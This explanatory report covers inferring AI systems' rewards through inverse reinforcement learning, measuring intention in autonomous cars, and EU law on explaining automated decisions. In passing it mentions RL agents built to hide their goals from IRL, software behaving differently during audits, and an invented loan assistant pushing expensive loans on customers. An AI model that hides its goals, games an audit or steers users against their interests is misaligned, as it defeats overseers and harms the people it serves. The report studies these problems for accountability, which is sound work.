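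To test this, the researchers selected 115 motorway scenes in which one vehicle closely followed another while others drove independently. They assumed that only the close pair influenced each other. The method found 83.5% of these assumed links. Its best F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 0.768 out of 1. That was much better than their earlier reward-based method, but another of their earlier methods, which did not rely on reward weights, scored higher. The main advantage of inferring rewards here is that the rewards give a reason for each link.

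The test did not check whether the reasons were right. In one scene the program correctly reported that two vehicles had probably affected each other, but in both of its simulated plans the vehicle veered off the road. Howard and colleagues blame this partly on the features, none of which covered staying in lane. They also warn that when the features omit a driver's real motive, other features may act as proxies for it.

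### Fixing the goal and inferring the bias

In medicine, people can often say roughly what a decision-maker ought to want. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) therefore suggest fixing the reward in advance and inferring how the decisions depart from it. They measure three kinds of departure: how readily the agent abandons its default behaviour to gain more reward (flexibility), how far its beliefs lean towards favourable possibilities (optimism), and how it responds to surprising evidence (adaptivity).

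They first tried this on simulated doctors. Half of the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points to the doctor's score, a wrong one subtracts 36 and each test subtracts 1. Two positive results in a row raise the probability of illness from 50% to 84%. An unbiased doctor waits for a third, which raises it to 93%, before diagnosing illness.

Two biased doctors both stop after the second test. One overrates the evidence, while the other reads it correctly but settles for less certainty. Ordinary Bayesian IRL attributed both doctors' haste to their values. It estimated that they treated a wrong diagnosis as 2.7 and 2.6 times as bad as a correct one was good, when the true figure for both was 3.6. The new method distinguished the two biases. A hospital would need to know which bias a doctor has, because the first doctor should learn how reliable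 the tests are and the second should wait for stronger evidence.

But the new method could do this only because it took the doctors' values as given. If a third doctor minded errors less, the method would wrongly identify a bias. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some such assumption is unavoidable, and they call their results "as-if" interpretations rather than facts about how clinicians think.

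They then studied real clinicians' decisions to order brain scans, using records of 1,626 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They assumed that each scan costs 1 point and that becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition earns 2.5. Their measure of optimism, *β*, works backwards, so that a high value means almost none. (It is unrelated to the *β* of Boltzmann rationality.)

| Patients | *β* | Optimism (1/*β*) |
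|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| With a genetic risk factor | 602 | 0.0017 |
| Women | 921 | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 2,265 | 0.0004 |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians were less optimistic about patients in these three groups, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. The second column of figures shows that clinicians were practically neutral about all three groups, although the differences between them look large in the first column. A simpler explanation, that clinicians were following a timetable, also has to be ruled out. In a research study, a protocol may determine when patients have scans, in which case the timing reveals nothing about clinicians' attitudes.

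### Checking a reward that nobody can look up

All three groups of researchers had some evidence that their results made sense, but of different kinds.

| Records | Tests on new data | Judgement | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Recognising an account from other samples | The researchers' reading of charts | Simulated traders in the 2012 study |
| Driving | None of a driver's later choices | Assumed links between vehicles, and a close look at four scenes | Alternative manoeuvres, but no drivers with known motives |
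| Medicine | Predicting scans for patients not used in fitting | Agreement with medical knowledge | Doctors with known biases |

Predicting new decisions is a good way to reject a bad reward function, but it often doesn't distinguish between several plausible ones. Jarrett and colleagues compared how well different models predicted which patients would have a scan. A neural network that imitated the clinicians without modelling their goals scored 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A model with an inferred reward scored 0.78, and their own model, with a fixed reward and inferred biases, scored 0.77. These differences were not statistically significant. The predictions were about equally good whether the decisions were modelled as the result of unusual values, unusual beliefs or habit.

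Predictions are a more informative test of inferred rewards when conditions change. Yang and colleagues expect the rewards they inferred to hold in other market conditions, but tested them only within the same month. A regulator could fit rewards to orders placed before a change in trading fees and check whether they predict the orders placed afterwards.

Expert judgement can expose absurd results, such as a planned route that takes a car off the road. It is less useful when a result is plausible but wrong, and experts may reject a true finding because it surprises them. If experts classified the cases before seeing the inferred rewards, their agreement would be stronger evidence for those rewards.

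Researchers can check whether a method gives the right answer by testing it on simulated agents, for which the right answer is known. Jarrett and colleagues used such a test to discover that ordinary IRL mistook two different biases for the same unusual values. Success in simulation shows that a method works on agents like the simulated ones, but it does not show whether real clinicians or traders resemble them.

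All three methods would also work on records from a self-driving car or a diagnostic program, because the calculations don't require a human decision-maker. The checks could be much stronger, because an operator can rerun a copy of the software. Investigators could replay a traffic scene without the overtaking car and see what the self-driving car does, instead of relying on a plan computed from inferred weights. They could also give a diagnostic program invented patients with two positive tests, or put a trading algorithm into a simulated market to see whether it spoofs.

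Fixing the reward in advance may suit AI systems better than it suits doctors. Auditors can ask a hospital that uses a diagnostic program how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than one more test. They can then measure how far the program departs from that answer, and the hospital cannot easily claim that they misunderstood what it wanted.

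## From an inferred goal to a finding of intention

Investigators who replay a traffic scene on a copy of a self-driving car's software can see what the car would have done in different traffic. After a collision, a forum usually also wants to know whether the car hit the pedestrian on purpose, through carelessness or by accident. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, think it plausible that makers of machines that harm people intentionally should answer to a higher standard than makers of machines that do so negligently or by accident. The premise that an inferred goal bears on what a person or firm must answer for therefore depends partly on whether the goal helps to tell these cases apart. (As with goals, a car can behave as if it intends something without being conscious.)

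### Aims, side effects and carelessness

Criminal law ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The names vary between countries, but the ranking is similar. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects the definitions used in England and the United States and adapts those of the more serious states of mind to software.

| State of mind | Legal test | Example with an autonomous car |
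|---|---|---|
| Aim (direct intent) | The result is the actor's purpose, or a necessary means to it | The car steers towards a pedestrian and follows when she steps aside |
| Foreseen side effect (oblique intent) | The result is not the purpose, but the actor knows it is virtually certain | To arrive on time, the car drives through a crowded market, having predicted that it will hit someone |
| Recklessness | The actor knows of an unjustifiable risk and takes it | The car predicts a 5% chance of hitting someone at a blind crossing and keeps its speed to save 3 seconds |
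| Negligence | The actor is unaware of the risk but should have known | The car predicts no risk, because its makers never trained it on people stepping out from behind trucks |

A pure accident is harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, as when someone falls from a bridge into the car's path.

The car's goal determines only whether an outcome was its aim. The cars in the last three rows could all have the same goal, to arrive on time. They differ in what they predicted and what they ought to have predicted, and IRL usually assumes an agent's predictions instead of inferring them.

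An actor can also intend a result that is unlikely. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that the shot will probably miss. If the shot kills the victim, the assassin still intended the death, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Similarly, a low probability of harm does not rule out intent when a car did everything it could to cause that harm.

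### Between the safest and the most dangerous driver

Cano Córdoba and colleagues deal with this by comparing the car with other drivers in the same position. They model the traffic as a Markov decision process and the harmful event as a set of states. At each moment, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of reaching that event under the car's own policy (*P*), under the most dangerous policy (*P*max) and under the safest one (*P*min). From these they define two numbers:

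intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

Suppose the most dangerous policy would cause a collision with probability 0.8, the safest with probability 0.1 and the car's own with probability 0.7. The scope is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 0.86. The car had a great deal of influence over the outcome and used most of it to make a collision more likely.

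Now suppose the car reaches a patch of ice, where the highest possible figure is 0.52, the lowest is 0.50 and the car's own is 0.52. The quotient is 1, the maximum, but the scope is only 0.02. The high quotient shows almost nothing about intention, because no driver could have made much difference.

For a whole sequence of events, the researchers average the scope over all the moments. They also average the quotient, giving more weight to moments with a larger scope. In their case study, if the scope is at least 0.5, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. They treat any other result as inconclusive.

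By these thresholds, the moment before the ice is evidence of intention. Adding the moment on the ice to the record leaves the quotient at 0.86 but lowers the average scope to 0.36, which makes the result inconclusive, even though nothing that happened on the ice was in the car's favour. An investigator should therefore have to justify where the record begins and ends.

The choice of drivers for comparison matters too. The researchers sensibly leave out unrealistic policies, such as stopping when nobody is near. But if the operator persuades the forum that any reasonable driver would have had at least a 0.6 chance of a collision before the ice, the quotient falls to (0.7 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.5 and the scope to 0.2, so the evidence of intention disappears.

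### A collision at a crosswalk

The researchers tried the method on a simulated car driving along a 60-metre road with a crosswalk. A parked truck hid a pedestrian from the car, and the road was slippery for 25 metres. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds up to 5 metres per second. It hit the pedestrian, and the researchers calculated a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18 for the events before the collision. Both figures were too low for a finding of intention.

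They then generated counterfactual scenarios that kept the movements that led to the collision but changed where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck blocked the view. The program analysed five new scenarios at a time and stopped when the evidence passed the thresholds or the number of scenarios reached a limit. The average scope rose to 0.33 after five new scenarios, 0.44 after ten and 0.50 after twenty. The whole calculation took just over five minutes.

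They also put two other drivers through the same scene. In his thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba explains that the researchers had programmed the original driver to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They designed another to ignore the pedestrian and a third to be cautious.

| Driver | Scenarios, including the original | Quotient | Scope | Result |
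|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The results match how the researchers designed the drivers, and changing the circumstances separated drivers that looked much the same in the original scene. The thesis suggests that a middling quotient, like that of the driver that ignored the pedestrian, indicates recklessness or negligence, but one such driver is not enough to establish this. The quotient also cannot distinguish recklessness from negligence, because the difference depends on whether the car knew of the risk.

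Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary and says everyone involved should ideally agree on them beforehand. He adds that a fuller validation would compare the method's findings with people's judgements of the drivers.

A forum should also check the definition of the harm. Both the paper and the thesis give a formula that counts a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Taken literally, the formula would count a collision with a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead. The "or" is presumably a mistake for "and", but even with "and", some near misses would count as collisions.

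### Testing one goal or searching for many

An investigator has to name the goal before calculating an intention quotient. A car can also get a high quotient for anything that tends to happen along with its real goal. IRL instead searches among many possible goals and compares them.

IRL can also work from logs, whereas the quotient requires the car's policy, which specifies what the car would do in every relevant state, including states that never occurred. If a neural network drives the car, someone must first translate the network into such a policy.

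An investigator who has only logs could combine the methods by inferring a reward, computing the policy that best pursues it and calculating that policy's quotient. The thesis mentions IRL as a possible preliminary step of this kind, but warns that the inferred model must be accurate enough. A smaller scope requires a more accurate model, because the quotient is calculated by dividing by the scope. If the inferred policy's probability of harm is wrong by 0.05, the quotient is wrong by about 0.07 when the scope is 0.7, but by 0.5 when the scope is 0.1.

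Accuracy is harder to achieve in the counterfactual scenarios. Making the road less slippery changes the likely results of braking, which can make predictions from an inferred reward inaccurate, as the school holidays did for the delivery robot. According to the thesis, some researchers have also developed reinforcement learning agents that hide their goals, and such agents might mislead IRL.

Both methods can also mistake a false belief for a goal. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and accelerates in slow zones. Its behaviour shows evidence of intentional speeding only in those zones, and its internal beliefs would show that it was trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba defends the finding of intention because, for other road users, this systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. The danger is the same, but a forum also has to decide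 what the maker did wrong, and repairing the sign reader would fix this car but not one whose goal was to speed. An investigator could distinguish the two by giving the car the correct limit through its map and checking whether it still speeds.

### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

Other researchers define intention by the agent's reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if he had been certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

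They built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, who put the idea in terms of expected utility *U*. An agent that takes action *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if, for some alternative action *a*′,

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

and no smaller set would do. The definition uses sets because an agent may need several reasons to act. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax. Suppose that any two of these benefits would be reason enough to give, but one alone would not. Guaranteeing one benefit would not stop the gift, but guaranteeing any two would, so all three are intended. The charity's newsletter is not, because the inequality holds without it.

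Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended outcome must be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video app that benefits most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make the viewer fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues' own definition excludes any outcome the agent does not believe it can influence.

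Both definitions depend on how the analyst describes the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the impact and the man's death, the agent intended the impact but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and a defendant's expert would presumably prefer the one with separate variables.

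To use these definitions, an investigator must know the agent's utility function. IRL could supply an estimate, but Ward and colleagues also offer a test that does not need it. The experimenter fixes the outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent finds the best policy whatever the experimenter changes, and departs from its usual policy only when doing so increases its utility.

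They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

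Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." By the test's standard, the model had therefore intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than fix the outcome. This is a serious difficulty with testing language models, because an experimenter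 who fixes an outcome by describing it in the prompt also gives the model new information.

### Harm that always accompanies the goal

All these methods have difficulty when a side effect always accompanies the goal. Suppose a car gets 10 points for arriving on time. The only quick route runs through a street market, where the car always injures someone and loses 1 point. If it waits, it arrives late, injures nobody and gets nothing. Another car gets 10 points for injuring someone and nothing for arriving on time. Both drive through the market every day, and their logs are identical.

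By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality, the punctual car intends to arrive on time but does not intend the injury. Driving through scores 9 points. If the injury were certain to happen anyway, waiting would score −1, so the car would still drive through. If arriving on time were guaranteed, waiting would score 10, so the car would wait. By the same test, the violent car intends the injury but does not intend to arrive on time.

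| Method | Punctual car: injury intended? | Violent car: injury intended? | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient | Yes (quotient 1, scope 1) | Yes (quotient 1, scope 1) | The policy and a model of the traffic |
| IRL | Undetermined | Undetermined | The log and a choice of features |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition | No | Yes | The car's reward and beliefs |
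| Ward and colleagues' behavioural test | No | Yes | A copy of the software to experiment on |

The quotient treats the cars alike because the policy most likely to get a car there on time is also the one most likely to injure someone. IRL has the same trouble here as with playgrounds and kerbs, since the log determines only the combined value of arriving and injuring. To tell the cars apart, the investigator has to find circumstances in which the best policy for arriving on time is no longer the one most likely to injure someone. If a slightly quicker side street opened, the punctual car would take it and its quotient for injury would fall to 0, while the violent car would still drive through the market. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' program could discover this only if the analyst had listed the side street among the circumstances to vary.

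Ward and colleagues' test breaks the link in another way. In a simulator, an experimenter could have another vehicle injure the same person whatever the car does. A car whose goal was to arrive on time would still drive through, but a car whose goal was to injure the person would no longer have a reason to.

Many people will think it wrong to clear the punctual car of any intention to injure, and they have support in law. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton considers an owner who blows up a plane for the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. The owner did not intend the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, or under an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and other colleagues. But English law allows a jury in such a case to find the intent needed for murder.

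Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent that intends a result also obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above a high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second alternative covers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are almost certain to die if it does. By this definition, the punctual car obliquely intends the injury if it predicted that the injury would happen. The investigator does not need to know the car's reward, so IRL adds nothing to this finding.

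Another of Ashton's proposals goes too far. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* would let a court infer an aim from the fact that the actor had an alternative less likely to cause the result. Ashton has in mind someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But the punctual car could have waited, so under this rule it directly intends the injury, and the distinction between aims and side effects disappears. Even a careful car would directly intend any collision it knew to be possible, because it could have stayed parked. Ashton recognises this problem and remarks that a car designed to avoid such outcomes might never leave the garage.

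### Whose forecast counts

Recklessness and negligence require a different calculation, because a careless driver need not want or expect any harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness for this purpose. In simplified form, it is

*δ* × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

where *δ* is how much more likely the action made the harm than the alternative would have, and *N* sets how far cost counts as an excuse. Before the ice, the car's policy had a 0.7 chance of causing a collision and the safest policy 0.1, so *δ* is 0.6. If the safest policy would have cost 2 units more and *N* is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.6 × 8/10 = 0.48. On the ice, *δ* is only 0.02. It equals the top line of the intention quotient, so a car with little influence over the outcome gets little blame, without any need for a separate threshold.

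The result depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A drunk driver may believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who has not read the warnings may believe a drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge both by the probabilities they should have had. An investigator could therefore do the calculation twice, using the car's own forecast to test for recklessness and a reasonable forecast to test for negligence. A car that predicts no risk at a blind crossing is not reckless, but if a reasonable forecast would have put the risk at 5% at full speed and 1% at low speed, *δ* is 0.04, which may be enough for negligence. Courts would still have to decide whether "reasonable" means reasonable for a person or for an algorithm.

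Neither an inferred reward nor an intention quotient contains the car's own forecast, so the investigator has to look for it in the software. Ashton regards being able to inspect the software as an advantage over cases with human defendants, whose minds nobody can inspect. But some reinforcement learning systems choose actions without explicitly predicting their consequences. If such a system drove the car, there may be no forecast, and the investigator would have to ask what the people who trained and tested it should have foreseen.

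## What the law asks of an explanation, and who must answer

When a car's software contains no forecast of harm, investigators have to question the people who built and tested it. The law determines whether those people must reply and what counts as an adequate reply. One of the most detailed rulings on the subject concerns a mobile phone company that refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK.

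The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which did little to explain the refusal. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm had broken data protection law by not giving her meaningful information. Vienna's city council had to enforce that decision but declined because it thought the firm had told CK enough. The firm had told her nothing more since the decision. CK challenged the council's refusal in a Viennese court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what an explanation must contain. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

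### What a refused applicant can demand

The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide it.

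The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so sending CK a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how it used them.

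An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the firm to disclose much more, including the formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The firm would also have had to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The CJEU did not give CK a right to see everything on the expert's list. If a firm objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

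The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR therefore governs a refusal that software makes alone, and Article 86 is most useful when a bank employee uses a score to help make the decision.

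Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date unchanged but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

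These changes make it unclear when people can use the right in Article 86. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and that the legislators chose not to delay it. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A bank that installed a credit model in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could stay outside these rules for years, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

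American law entitles a refused applicant to a shorter explanation, but in more cases. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person or a program made the decision. A low score is not a sufficient reason, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be acceptable. CK would have received a few such phrases and no account of the procedure that produced them.

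### One refusal and ten thousand decisions

Suppose that a bank's software refuses Anna a loan. An auditor studies 10,000 of the software's decisions and infers a reward of 1 point for a loan that the borrower repays, −12 for a loan that ends in default and 0 for a refusal. If *p* is the probability of default, the software gains by lending when

(1 − *p*) − 12*p* > 0

which means when *p* is below 1/13, or 7.7%. The auditor can now tell a regulator how cautious the software is, but Anna still doesn't know why it refused her.

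Anna was refused the loan because the software put her risk of default at 9%. If her credit history had been five years long instead of two, the software would have put the risk at 6% and approved the loan. This is the sort of explanation the CJEU suggested. The inferred reward supplies the cut-off of 7.7%, but not Anna's forecast or the effect of her credit history. To get these, the auditor has to ask the bank or run the software on an altered copy of her application.

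The auditor also needed the software's forecasts to infer the penalty of 12. An outsider would probably have to use actual default rates instead. If the software estimates everyone's risk at twice the true rate, it refuses people whose true risk is above 3.8%, and the outsider would infer a penalty of 25.

| What Anna can ask | What the inferred reward supplies | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
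| Which of her data did the software use? | Nothing reliable, because the auditor chose the features | The bank's record of the inputs |
| How did those data lead to a refusal? | The cut-off of 7.7% | Her forecast and what raised it |
| What would have changed the result? | Whether a given forecast is low enough | A rerun with different data |
| What part did the software play in the bank's decision? | Nothing | The bank's procedures and its staff's account |

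A pattern can also be wrong about a particular person. If the inferred reward correctly predicts 97% of the 10,000 decisions, it is wrong about 300 of them, and Anna's may be one. The bank could not quote the auditor's finding as its reason for refusing her, because the law requires it to explain what the software actually did with her data.

But examining many decisions can reveal something Anna's explanation leaves out. Suppose the software lends to people in other districts at risks of up to 10%. The bank could truthfully tell Anna that a longer credit history would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different address would have worked too. An auditor who fitted the reward separately for each district would find the difference. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should enable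 people to recognise discrimination and complain about it. To do that, an applicant may need the auditor's finding as well as the explanation she was given.

CK's expert asked for both kinds of information. An examiner with a year of scores and the data behind them could estimate the weights independently and check whether they really were equal. A simple regression might be enough, and the examiner would not need to know the system's goal.

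### Turning a finding into evidence

None of the European rules described here mentions inferred rewards, so a forum would probably treat an inferred reward like other expert evidence. An opposing expert would look for gaps in the data and for assumptions that favoured one side. To prepare for this, an examiner needs the operator's records.

Article 12 of the AI Act will help with some of those records. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, it requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system, and they need not contain everything that IRL requires, such as the options open to the system at each decision or its forecasts. Article 12 sets no period for keeping them, and Articles 19 and 26 generally require only six months. CK's dispute had reached a court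 by 2019 and was still unresolved in early 2025, so logs kept for the minimum period would not have helped her.

An order to preserve evidence therefore matters. The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, order an operator to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary. This power covers only the systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. A bank's own credit software would normally come under a national authority.

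The examiner also needs access to the system. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a controller. The AI Office can order operators to give access to their systems and explain them. It can also appoint independent experts and impose daily penalties on an operator that refuses to submit to an investigation. The examiner should ask for a working copy, because source code alone may not be enough. Kroll and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, observe that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. With a working copy, the examiner can resubmit Anna's application with a different address. A system may behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use, so the examiner should compare the test results with logs from before the operator knew about the audit.

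Before opening those logs, the examiner should write down the features, the assumption about rationality, the prior and the result that would count as a finding. Otherwise, the examiner could try many versions of the analysis and report the most striking one. Suppose the software ignores postcodes, and each version has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a postcode penalty. If the examiner tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one finds a penalty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

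Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. If the penalty for a default could be anywhere from 9 to 16 points, the cut-off could be anywhere from 10% down to 5.9%. Anna's forecast of 9% lies between these, so the finding would not show whether her refusal fitted the usual pattern. It would still show that the software treats a default as at least nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good, which may be all a regulator wants to know. The range covers only the uncertainty within the chosen model, so the examiner should also describe any quite different reward functions that fit the record equally well.

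Finally, the operator must have a chance to reply. The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to send an operator its preliminary findings before it decides that the operator has broken the rules. The operator can also see the Office's file, subject to the protection of business secrets, but not the Office's internal documents. The examiner's data and code should go into the part of the file that the operator can see, so that the operator's own expert can repeat the analysis.

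In Anna's case, the bank might show that the software also applies a legal limit on borrowers' debts, which the examiner's analysis left out. Many refusals that seemed to reflect a heavy penalty on default would then have a different cause. The examiner could check this by repeating the inference on applicants whose debts were well below the limit. If the inferred penalty fell from 12 to 5, the bank would have been right to object.

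### Who answers for a harmful goal

Even if the operator accepts the finding, it describes only the software. Suppose a bank offers a loan assistant built on another company's language model, and brokers use it for their customers. An auditor infers that the assistant favours expensive loans. The log of its recommendations could look the same whether this goal came from the developer, the bank or the brokers.

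| Source of the goal | What might have happened | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's reward | The developer rewarded the model for closing sales | Training code, data behind the reward, copies of the model from each stage, tests before release |
| Bank's settings | The bank's standing instructions told the assistant to promote expensive loans | Dated versions of the instructions, records of any further training, the names of those who approved them |
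| User's instruction | A broker asked for the loan with the highest commission | The whole conversation and the account that sent each message |

An examiner with a working copy can partly separate these influences. For example, the examiner could test the assistant on cases in which the cheaper loan is clearly better for the customer, and count how often it recommends the expensive one.

| | No instruction from the broker | Broker asks for the highest commission |
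|---|---|---|
| Neutral settings | 20% | 25% |
| Bank's settings | 50% | 70% |

The bank's settings alone add 30 percentage points and the broker's request alone adds 5, but together they add 50. The remaining 15 points appear only when the two are combined, and no calculation can decide whether the bank or the broker should answer for them. The 20% that occurs with neutral settings comes from the model. The test cannot show whether the developer rewarded this behaviour or the model learned it from sales material in its training text, so the forum would need the training records. Novelli and colleagues list similar possible sources of discrimination by AI systems, including biased data, programming errors, misuse and existing discrimination in society, and note that several can combine.

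The law can place the duty to explain on someone who lacks the information. When a bank automatically refuses anyone whose score from a credit agency is below a certain level, it is hard to say whether the bank or the agency makes the decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU counted the score itself as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, because people would otherwise lose protection (Matheson, *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*). The court noted that the lender would probably not know how the agency had calculated the score (IAPP, *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*).

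Article 86 instead places the duty on the deployer, which may know as little as that lender and will have to get the information from its supplier. Article 25 of the AI Act requires firms to share information and technical access along the supply chain, and the 2026 amendments add fines for breaches. But for credit systems, these duties too are postponed until December 2027.

Having to explain a decision is also different from being to blame for it. Baldoni and colleagues propose that an agent can be accountable for a process only if it controls the process and is aware of the situation it must account for. On this test, the developer answers for the training reward and the broker for the request. The bank answers for its settings, and for continuing to use the assistant after complaints had made it aware of the problem. The test seems too lenient on a bank that never checked what the assistant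 was recommending, since the bank could have found out. Evidence that the assistant acted intentionally would not show whether the developer, the broker or the bank gave it the aim, though *Towards Responsible AI* presents such evidence as useful for determining responsibility.

### When an explanation replaces accountability

Some researchers worry that the demand for explanations distracts from accountability. Baldoni and colleagues complain that people often treat the two as interchangeable. They think most AI systems lack a channel that carries an account of a failure to someone entitled to ask for it and able to act on it. CK's experience supports their view. The firm gave her an explanation, which the city council accepted, but the Viennese court later saw clear signs that the explanation contradicted the facts.

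An inferred reward could make this problem worse, because it makes it easy to talk about the software as if it were the wrongdoer. If the bank announces that its assistant "had learned to prefer expensive loans" and promises to retrain it, the public may think it has heard the whole story and not ask who wrote the instructions or who profited from them. BEUC similarly fears that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines.

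Williams and colleagues also think that explanations achieve little unless someone must answer for them, and conclude that explanation should serve accountability. What a firm must explain then depends on who is asking and by what standard. The CJEU takes much the same view of the GDPR, seeing the right to an explanation mainly as a way for people to contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. On this basis, BEUC proposes that consumers first ask the deployer for an explanation, and then be able to complain to a public authority if the explanation suggests that the deployer broke the rules.

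This answer is good in principle, but it depends on an authority that acts on complaints. CK had a final judgment against the firm and still had to go to court to have it enforced. An auditor cannot fix that, but can make an inferred reward harder to substitute for accountability by reporting it with the decisions that produced it and the people who made them. The report on the loan assistant would then give the bank's instructions beside the figures of 20% and 50%, and a regulator could ask the manager who approved those instructions to justify the difference.
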